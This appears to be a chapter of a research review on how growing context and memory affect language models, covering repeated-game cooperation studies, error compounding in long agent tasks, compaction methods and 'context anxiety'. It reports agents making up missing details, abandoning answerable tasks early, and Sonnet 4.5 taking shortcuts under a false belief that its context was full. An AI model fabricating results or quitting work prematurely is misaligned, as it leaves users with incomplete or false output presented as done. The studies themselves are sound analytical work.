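Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how much of the past a model could see. (This is a different Liu from the one behind *Lost in the Middle*.) Two or three copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds. Each copy saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds as a list of moves and payoffs. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, told the model to maximise its total payoff in the long run, and asked it to reason briefly before choosing. The researchers tested seven open models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, and ran each combination three times. They used four games:

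- The Prisoner's Dilemma had larger payoffs than those above, in the same order.
- In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep a point or put it in a pool, which grows by half and is split equally. Each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do, but keeping the point always pays the individual more.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the claims match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus 2 for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
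- In the Trust Game, both players get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, and one of them can get 20 by defecting against a cooperator.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in seven of the 28 combinations of model and game, by the number of past rounds each copy could see:

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
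| Gemma-3-12B, Trust | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, Trust | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout, Public Goods | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

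Models usually cooperated far less with no history than with a round or two of it, since a player can't reward or punish moves it doesn't see. Beyond a few rounds, more history lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations, which is the "memory curse" of the title. The size of the drop varied widely among those 18. In the Trust Game, the cooperation rate fell by 85 points between two rounds of history and 80 for GPT-OSS-120B, but by only 3 for Mistral.

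Players usually earned less when cooperation fell. Gemma's average payoff in the Trust Game dropped from 8.59 to 5.19, not far above the 4 that each player gets when both always defect. But payoffs can fall much less than the cooperation rate. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, while its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, because a claim of 4 doesn't count as cooperation.

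Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in cooperation to how long a defection stays in the models' history. The models' choices are partly random, so eventually one copy defects and the other retaliates. Both moves soon drop out of a two-round history, but they remain in an 80-round history for 80 rounds, while further retaliations accumulate. Models' tendency to continue patterns in their own earlier output may strengthen the effect.

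This account fits the large differences between runs with identical settings. With 40 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma averaged 34.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.6 percentage points. That would be consistent with almost complete cooperation in one run and almost none in the other two. Three runs are too few to give a reliable average when a game can end up at either extreme.

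### The ten settings that stayed cooperative

In the other ten combinations, which the researchers call immune, cooperation stayed at or near 100% as the history grew from two rounds to 80, although Qwen dipped to 90.2% at ten rounds in the Trust Game, below the paper's own 95% cutoff. Immunity depended on the game as well as the model. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever it had any history, but it was among the worst affected in the Trust Game.

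Liu and colleagues attribute the result to a general tendency to cooperate and an understanding of cooperation's long-run benefits. Some of the written reasoning supports this explanation. After one player defected in the Public Goods Game, Qwen cooperated again, with the written rationale that this could signal to the player that cooperation was possible.

But some of these models may never have faced a long record of defections. Five of the ten settings are in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in four of those the models cooperated 100.0% of the time at every history length above zero, so their 80-round records contained almost no defections. A model has good reason to keep cooperating with a partner who has long cooperated, but this doesn't prove that it would forgive defections. Llama-3.3-70B was immune in the other three games but cooperated only 6.9% of the time in the Trust Game when its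 80-round record contained many defections.

### Changing the record without changing its length

A longer history contains both more text and more defections. To separate them, the researchers kept the Trust Game's history at 80 rounds and replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. They left only the most recent rounds real. These are the percentages of cooperative moves:

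| Model | All 80 rounds real | 40 real | 20 real | 10 real | 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 31.6 | 53.8 | 65.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2 | 11.6 | 45.6 | 70.8 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 10.6 | 24.8 | 46.0 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 32.7 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 13.5 | 18.4 | 26.4 | 36.3 |

The prompts in every column contain the same number of rounds, so length can't explain why cooperation rose from left to right. A longer record also raised cooperation when the added rounds were friendly. All five models cooperated more with two real rounds and 78 invented ones than with only two real rounds, and Gemma's rate rose from 51.2% to 84.0%.

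This is the study's clearest evidence that the content of the record matters. It doesn't show that length has no effect, because the invented rounds removed bad news and also gave false evidence that the partner was trustworthy. A model that trusted such a partner was using its record sensibly. A test with two real rounds and neutral padding as long as the other 78 would have isolated the effect of length.

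Another Traveler's Dilemma test compared two invented records of past rounds, equal in length and each followed by two real rounds. In the first record, both players claimed 5 in every round. The second also included rounds in which both claimed 2. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time with the first record and 3.1% with the second, and Mistral cooperated 52.4% and 28.8% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated with both. However, the second record had the same mix of claims as real games. If the researchers took that mix from Llama's own games, Llama's record contained hardly any low claims, and its result would be weak evidence that it keeps cooperating after them.

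Editing a model's record of past rounds makes little difference if its partner never cooperates. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI and Google models play 20 rounds against a program that always defected. For the last six rounds, they removed the program's defections from the record or cut the record to the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation fell by 4.4 to 7.0 points after these changes, compared with 5.4 points in games where they didn't edit the record.

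Monoli and colleagues conclude that the models had settled into a pattern that persisted after the evidence for it was deleted. A simpler explanation is that the program kept defecting, so new evidence replaced whatever the researchers deleted. Defecting was also the right response to the program. The reported averages include runs in which the models had no memory, where editing the history could hardly have affected their choices.

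### Players with unequal memories

Liu and colleagues also paired two copies of the same model, one with two rounds of history and one with 80. In the Trust Game, the copy with the longer history cooperated less for all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout, whose short-memory copy cooperated 32.3% of the time and whose long-memory copy cooperated 4.2% of the time. Both copies played the same rounds, so the gap can't be explained by a bad run of moves that affected both equally.

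The players' roles might explain part of this result, because the short-memory copy was always Player 1 and the game's payoffs differ by role. The researchers call the long-memory copy a "grudge-holder", but a player that keeps defecting against a cooperative partner may also be exploiting that partner. The published rates don't distinguish grudge-holding from exploitation, and the paper doesn't report each player's earnings in these games.

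In the three-player Public Goods Game, adding long-memory players didn't always reduce cooperation. In a group of GPT-OSS-20B copies, the one with a short memory cooperated 37.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the two with long memories. But groups of Llama-4-Scout cooperated more when they mixed memory lengths (89–90%) than when every copy saw two rounds (83%) or 80 rounds (46%).

### Changing how the model reasons

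The researchers next tested whether a different style of reasoning would prevent the decline. They trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the Public Goods Game that focused on future rounds. With 80 rounds of history, this training raised its cooperation rate from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game, from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma. Its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming hardly changed.

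The result shows that an 80-round history does not necessarily make this model defect. It is weaker evidence that thinking about the future caused the improvement. The team selected the examples by their reasoning, without looking at the move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate.

Liu and colleagues reply that the training carried over to games with different labels. But in the prompts they published, the cooperative move is called A0 in three of the four games, including the one used for training. It is A3 only in the Traveler's Dilemma, where the results were unstable and 12–25% of runs at some history lengths collapsed into low claims. Useful controls would have included training on cooperative examples that don't mention the future, and games against a partner who defects, since a model that always cooperates is easy to exploit.

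In the last test, the models gave only their moves, without written reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the Trust Game, compared with 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned. The paper highlights the game where reasoning reduced cooperation the most for each model, which makes the effect look more general than it is. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven. The average difference was about 10 percentage points.

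Reasoning can't be the whole cause, because even without reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the Trust Game fell from 90.6% to 1.6% as its history grew. Some models may have given a fixed answer instead of judging their partner. Without reasoning, Gemma cooperated 100% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0% in the Public Goods Game at nearly every history length. At three rounds, however, its Public Goods rate jumped to 79.2%, close to its rate with reasoning. Several other models showed a similar jump at that length, so the researchers may have used the wrong prompt for those runs.

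### Is constant defection cautious?

Liu and colleagues describe the long-memory players as "risk-minimizing". The description fits a single round, because a defector in the payoff table above gets at least 1 point, while a cooperator may get nothing. After 255 rounds of the Trust Game, Gemma reasoned this way when it chose to keep defecting for a consistent 4 points a round.

Over the whole game, however, the pair loses many points through this protection, since each player could be getting 10. Whether a player's refusal to cooperate reflects caution depends on what the player believes. A player who thinks an offer has a fair chance of success, but won't give up a point to make it, is extremely cautious. One who is certain that the partner will never respond is acting sensibly given that belief, though the belief may be false. The researchers didn't ask the models what they expected their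 partners to do, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, measured a model's beliefs about its opponent. They had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against programs with fixed strategies, always showing it the last ten rounds. After each sentence of its reasoning, they calculated how likely the model was to name each strategy as its opponent's and how likely it was to defect.

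One program played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The best response is to cooperate. But the model's probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten, while the average probability it assigned to the program playing tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 to 0.43. As mutual defections accumulated in the record, the model increasingly misidentified the program as one that always defects.

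The mistake is understandable. If the model defects in every visible round, tit-for-tat copies it and produces the same record as a strategy of always defecting. The model could tell the two apart only by offering to cooperate. As long as it defects, its record won't contain the evidence that it should cooperate, much as a player who never tries one arm of a bandit can't learn that it is the best one.

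The model also abandoned correct answers while reasoning. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong strategy for tit-for-tat, it had held the right one earlier in its reasoning. Reasoning lowered its probability of making the best move against tit-for-tat from 0.71 to 0.35, but raised that probability against the other four programs. For this model, at least, the defensive play comes partly from a false belief about the partner, so it isn't evidence that the model dislikes risk.

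### What the models write about their partners

Liu and colleagues support their explanation with keyword counts from more than 378,000 pieces of reasoning. They counted forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", as a share of all terms about the future, risk and the past. With 80 rounds of history, this share averaged 0.504 in the immune settings and 0.340 in the rest. In a second count, defensive words hardly became more common with longer histories, while cooperative words became rarer. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand.

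These counts are weak evidence of why the models defect. After 80 rounds of mutual defection, a model has less reason to write "mutual benefit", so the vocabulary may change because the play has changed. The lists also don't account for context, so "consistently" and "pattern" count as signs of defensive, backward-looking reasoning even when the model is describing a partner who has consistently cooperated.

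Keywords may also miss ideas that influence a model without appearing in its written reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that estimates which words a model's internal activity is leading towards at each point. In 70.6% of rounds, words such as "punish" and "retaliate" were among the top 20 candidates at some point but never appeared in the written reasoning. The figure was 73.9% for "exploit" and its variants. This doesn't prove that the hidden ideas affected the model's choices, because a word can be a candidate without having much influence, and the researchers didn't test whether removing these ideas changed how the model played.

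### Memory in a simulated population

Longer memory also reduced cooperation in a population of Gemini agents, but the direction may not be the same for every model. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, placed 100 agents on a plane, where each moved about and played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its neighbours. Each agent had a set of personality scores and saw up to three past encounters with each neighbour. These are the shares of agents that cooperated, averaged over ten runs of 500 steps:

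| Past encounters visible | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Gemini agents without memory gathered in large cooperative clusters. When agents remembered one past encounter, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and when they remembered three, they scattered and defected. The average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 2.5. Scattering limits losses here, because each player loses up to one point when both defect, and an agent with no neighbours loses nothing. But it also gives up the gains from cooperating. Gemini's decline was milder when the agents had no assigned personalities.

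Gemma's figures show the opposite trend, but they are provisional. Hishiki and colleagues left them out of a revised version of the paper pending further validation. If they are confirmed, the same rules and the same amount of memory can have opposite effects in two models from one company.

The Gemini result and *The Memory Curse* seem to conflict because their agents started with different amounts of information. In *The Memory Curse*, moving from no history to one round usually raised cooperation. Gemini agents with no memory could already see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, which is roughly what a one-round history provides. Beyond that level, more memory lowered cooperation in both studies, though for Gemini the fall came after a single extra encounter.

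## Growing context in long agent tasks

During a long task, an agent's wrong guesses, failed commands and fruitless searches stay in context alongside its successes. These mistakes can affect its later actions for as long as they remain there, just as one defection can affect later play in a repeated game. But even an agent that was equally reliable at every step would fail many long tasks, so any effect of the growing context has to be judged against that baseline.

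### How small errors compound

As with the ten-step plans earlier, small risks multiply over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting t steps in a row right is

pᵗ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only about 37% of 100-step tasks without a mistake, even though it never becomes less careful.

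Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that an agent completes with probability s:

t = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Reliability per step | Chance of 100 flawless steps | Longest task with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look like a tiny gain in a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long. Both formulas assume that one mistake ruins the task and that the error rate stays constant. Real agents can often repair a mistake, so the formulas underestimate how long a task they can complete. The formulas overestimate this length if errors become more frequent as the context grows.

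### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge to test whether the error rate stays constant from turn to turn. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

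The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn, either because the context was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier turns themselves, in the model's own format and with a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. After an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to produce likely continuations, since the most likely continuation of a record full of errors may be another error.

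Larger models overcame the effect of length but not self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but did worse as the share of planted errors rose.

Self-conditioning makes flawed runs worse, but it can't reduce the chance of a flawless run because it begins only after the first mistake. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step until the first mistake and 5% afterwards. The chance of 100 flawless steps is still 37%, but the average number of mistakes rises from 1 to about 2.5. The extra mistakes may leave the agent unable to recover, even if it could have repaired a single one.

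Reasoning removed self-conditioning in this task. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text. The models' reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers. Asking other models to work step by step didn't remove self-conditioning. Telling Gemma models to recheck the total every turn helped at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner.

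A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in context so that old mistakes drop out, also helped. Gemma-3-12B stayed accurate for longer as the researchers shortened its window. The method suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. But an agent that learned of a spending limit in its third step would lose that information once the step left the window.

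Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three agent tests, using other researchers' notes on each failure. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled it. For example, one shopping agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates depend on how Sinha and colleagues interpreted the notes, and nobody controlled the errors in these runs. An agent may also repeat itself because it can't find a better approach.

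### Recognition, arithmetic and counting

Keeping a running total combines several abilities, and a growing context may not affect them all equally. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored three abilities separately as Qwen3-8B kept a 400-step ledger without reasoning. Each message contained a record with a short code and two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag the record as a duplicate. Otherwise, it had to number the record, copy the code and add the two numbers.

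Over 20 runs, the model never misnumbered a record, and its error rate in copying and adding was roughly steady. But its rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half to 11 in the second. Codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps were no harder to recognise late in the run than early. The extra errors came from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps before, and from new codes wrongly flagged as duplicates. The model made one such false alarm in 3,860 new records before step 200 and 39 in 3,740 afterwards. The later records came with both a longer context and more codes to confuse, so the study doesn't show which mattered more.

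Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each new record. The block appeared only in the current message, so it lengthened the prompt at step 100 only from about 5,900 tokens to 6,700. The numbering failed in all 20 runs, while the error rate in copying and adding barely changed. A shorter, useful list of the codes seen so far reduced errors in recognising duplicates, but the numbering again failed in every run. Added context can therefore improve one part of a task and damage another, and a single success rate would not show this.

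In a further test, Serval made one number in the model's record 10 too high. The error was still there 20 steps later in all 20 runs. When the correct number appeared before every message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. The simplest explanation is that the model adds one to whatever number it wrote last. This differs from self-conditioning because each later addition is correct and only the starting point is wrong.

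Mistakes can also persist in conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per turn. Average performance was 65%, compared with 90% when models received the whole instruction at once. Models that made a mistake usually didn't recover. An early answer based on partial information may mislead a model later, but this comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the model also has to combine information from several turns.

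### The same task with more to read

Real agents have to find information as well as remember it. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, kept the agent's instructions fixed and increased the amount of data it had to search. They built 15 tasks around simulated email, calendars, databases and online shops. In one, the agent collects exam dates from a course website and emails, and enters them in a spreadsheet. A program can fill these services with more courses, messages and distractors. The researchers measured the size of each environment by the number of tokens needed to read all the information in it. These are the percentages of tasks that agents completed:

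| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

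Other things change along with context length across this table. A larger environment can also mean more entries to get right, so errors compound. DeepSeek's window held only 130,000 tokens and Claude's 200,000, and when a run exceeded the window, the software cut the oldest text.

For most models, the number of tool calls and the total length of the run rose at first but levelled off at about 96,000 tokens. The amount of data kept growing, so the agents checked a smaller share of it. One agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found no match and stopped. It appears to have wrongly concluded that it had seen the whole catalogue, although Zeng and colleagues describe such agents as "impatient". Other agents ignored a required file format or copied a value incorrectly after finding the right one. Claude and DeepSeek made more tool calls than the other models,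 largely because they had to fetch information again after it had dropped out of their context windows.

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the length of the agent's record more directly. A program played a game of guessing a hidden Pokémon, received feedback on each attribute after every wrong guess, and saved the log. Models then answered questions about logs of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. At 1 million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash had fallen below 40 and GPT-4.1 below 30, while Grok 4.1 still scored above 50 at 2 million. The models took no actions themselves, so the test measures how well they use a long record but not whether they would stop early.

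The researchers also filled logs of similar length in two ways. In one version, the search tool returned only candidates that met every requirement, so the log needed hundreds of short turns to reach its full length. In the other, the tool returned a long list for every attribute, so the log had fewer but longer turns. Models often did better with fewer turns on questions about the feedback on guesses, and better with shorter lists on questions about the tool's output. The difficulty of a log therefore depends on where the evidence is as well as on the number of tokens.

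### Giving up early

Web search tasks show more clearly when agents stop. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. Another model classified each run by whether the agent answered confidently, gave an answer it doubted, gave up without a solution, or ran out of turns or context space before answering.

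Confident errors were more common in short runs. In long runs, agents mostly gave up or gave wrong answers they marked as uncertain, well before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a test that uses hard-to-find facts, 53% of Qwen3.5's runs and 58% of GLM-4.7's ended in one of these two ways.

Longer runs thus ended more often in abstentions or openly doubtful answers, which looks like greater caution. But hard questions also lead to longer searches, so the models could have been responding sensibly to difficulty. To check this, Xia and colleagues ran every question five times. Even on questions that a model usually got right, many of its failures were early stops of this kind, where it gave up on a question it could answer.

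The researchers also had a model mark the steps in which an agent was making no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with more of these steps were generally more likely to end with the agent giving up or giving a doubtful wrong answer. Longer runs were also generally more likely to end this way than shorter runs with a similar share of unproductive steps. Both length and a record of failure seem to matter, although the questions in these groups may have differed in difficulty.

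Asking the agents to keep searching, up to twice per run, hardly helped. On BrowseComp, the rate of such endings fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. If low effort alone explained these endings, the request should have made a larger difference.

### Compaction and eviction

Removing part of the record did change how these agents behaved. Compaction usually begins when the context reaches a set length. The software has the model summarise the history, then keeps only the summary, the original instructions and sometimes the latest few steps. Eviction deletes material, such as old tool results, by a fixed rule without summarising it. A third approach gives part of the work to a sub-agent, which has its own context and returns only its conclusion.

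Xia and colleagues compared these methods with a limit of 100 turns. The table shows Qwen3.5's results on BrowseComp. All columns but the last are percentages of runs, and the percentage of confident errors is the remainder after subtracting the other outcomes.

| Method | Right | Gave up, or doubtful and wrong | Confident and wrong | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0 | 53.4 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
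| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 38.0 | 57.7 |
| Delete all but the last tool result at 32,000 tokens | 44.6 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 40.8 |
| Keep tool results from the last three turns | 43.8 | 33.8 | 18.2 | 4.2 | 40.5 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 30.4 | 57.4 |

With compaction, agents almost never gave up, but most of the runs where they otherwise would have ended with no answer instead. The agents searched more than twice as much and often reached the turn limit. Deleting tool results led to fewer unfinished runs but more confident errors, perhaps because it removed evidence against wrong answers.

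Raising the compaction threshold from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens changed how the agents failed more than how often they succeeded. Early stops rose from 2.4% to 20.2% and unfinished runs fell from 38.0% to 16.0%, while accuracy fell only from 46.6% to 45.0%. Compaction may therefore help partly because it leads agents to search more. On another test set, xbench-DeepSearch, a vote among several independent attempts with full histories matched or beat the best context-management method for the same number of tool calls.

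Compaction can lose a fact that the agent will need later. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had verified four clues to the name of a mushroom. A summary made at the wrong moment dropped them, and the agent guessed. The researchers also tracked a small Qwen model's answers to hard mathematics problems over 12 rounds of summarising. The answers changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times (40.4% of these changes). Skipping every summary that came when the answer was already right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%.

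Fang and colleagues found a similar problem with four systems that store an agent's history outside its context and retrieve parts of it. The systems mostly did worse than the same model reading the full log, and only one did better, by a slight margin at 32,000 tokens. Every clue in the guessing game can rule out candidates, so losing a clue may change the answer. The exact counts in the summaries of bandit games avoid this problem because they keep everything a player needs to compare the arms.

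On LOCA-bench, with 128,000 tokens of data, simple compaction and eviction made little difference. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clear old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Let the agent keep notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Let the agent call tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |
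| Show the remaining room in the window | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |

Each figure comes from 75 runs, so compaction's gain of two tasks for DeepSeek and Gemini and loss of two for GPT-5.2 could easily be chance. Calling tools from code helped all three models. The agent writes a program that reads every page of a catalogue and returns only the matching products, so most of the text never enters the context. The agent is also less likely to stop after the first page.

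Sub-agents can fail too. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's agent software, which offers sub-agents, the model's score fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. In some runs, it started sub-agents without the tools they needed and had to redo the work itself. Its context kept growing, and it eventually made up some of the missing details, which is closer to recklessness than giving up is.

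### Letting the model manage its context

A fixed threshold ignores what the agent is doing when compaction begins. Li and colleagues instead paused the agent at regular intervals and gave it a short list of conditions. It was to compact if it had finished part of the task or was close to an answer, and to continue if it was stuck or in the middle of an argument. These are average accuracies over three sets of search questions:

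| Model | Full history | Compact at 30% of the window | Model decides, with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9 | 54.7 | 59.2 |

Each question also cost about half as much as with the full history. The conditions mattered, because GLM-4.7-Flash scored only 41.0% when it decided when to compact without them. But in tests by Xia and colleagues, Qwen3.5 had the same average accuracy, 59.3%, whether it compacted when it was stuck or at a fixed token threshold.

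A model can also choose what to remove from its context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let the model see how full its context was and replace any range of past steps with a summary. The software kept the originals, so the model could fetch them later. On 90 questions about American public finances, with a context limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% with this method and 21% with automatic compaction. The advantage shrank at higher limits, and Claude Opus 5.5 rarely used the method.

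*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested which parts of a context management system matter. On LOCA-bench, Gemini 3 Flash completed 17 of 75 tasks with an ordinary growing history. It completed 38 when it could move blocks of text out of context, recover exact copies, and see the size of each block and the remaining room. It completed 34 without recovery and 28 without the size display. When the model couldn't see the sizes, it moved out 255 blocks, far more than necessary, and retrieved text 57 times, compared with 69 blocks and 105 retrievals when it could.

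### Context anxiety

Models may also stop too soon if they misjudge how much room they have left in the context window. "Context anxiety" is an informal name for hurrying or finishing early because a model treats its window as nearly full. The name doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) is an early first-hand report from the maker of the coding agent Devin. It says that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it apparently estimated that its context window was almost full, even with plenty of room left. Anthropic had given the model a built-in way to track its available tokens, but Cognition found that it consistently underestimated how many remained. Cognition solved the problem by turning on a million-token window while still stopping the model at 200,000 tokens. This suggests that the apparent limit affected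 the model more than the amount of text did. But Cognition gave no counts or controlled comparison, so the report is best treated as an observation.

The last row of the LOCA-bench table is closer to a controlled test, because the tasks and the actual context window stayed the same while the software added a report, after each tool call, of how much of the window was left. DeepSeek completed three tasks instead of eight, and its average run fell from 191,000 tokens to 149,000, as would be expected from context anxiety. Gemini completed 25 tasks instead of 16. GPT-5.2 completed two more tasks, and its runs became more than four times as long. The same information seems to have had opposite effects on different models, though DeepSeek's loss of five tasks is small enough to be partly chance.

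In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) looked for the behaviour in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. They attributed a failure to anxiety when the model gave up and wrote that it lacked the capacity or tokens to finish. Anxiety, by this definition, accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Models overestimated their token use by about 24% in runs with such statements and underestimated it by 19% in other runs.

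The researchers argue that the overestimates cause models to give up. But they asked for the estimates after each attempt and didn't vary the limit the model thought it had, so the link may not be causal. Giving up can also be reasonable. With 12 disks, a full solution takes 4,095 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without an error less than 2% of the time. Training on successful solutions without such statements cut the behaviour by more than half.

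Models are bad at estimating the size of their own context. When Xu and colleagues asked four models to do this during real tasks, the models' typical errors ranged from 43% to 84%. The errors in total size disappeared when a display showed the models their context size. *Context Language Models* (2026) also reports that models' estimates get worse in long contexts and that simple hints improve them.

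Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" for a related behavior, compacting while there is still plenty of room. They normally told models to consider compacting only when the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, and with a 128,000-token limit, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% instead of 84%. Claude Opus 5.5, which had almost never compacted with the instruction, did so at 16%. At limits of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus showed no comparable loss. For Kimi and DeepSeek, the information lost through this apparently cautious behavior seems to have hurt more than the extra room helped.

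Opus also tended to finish when warned that its context was nearly full. With a 64,000-token limit, it answered in most such cases, while the other models mostly compacted their context and kept working. The warning was accurate, so Opus hadn't misjudged the limit, but it could also have compacted its context and continued.

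## Long context, stored memory and refusals

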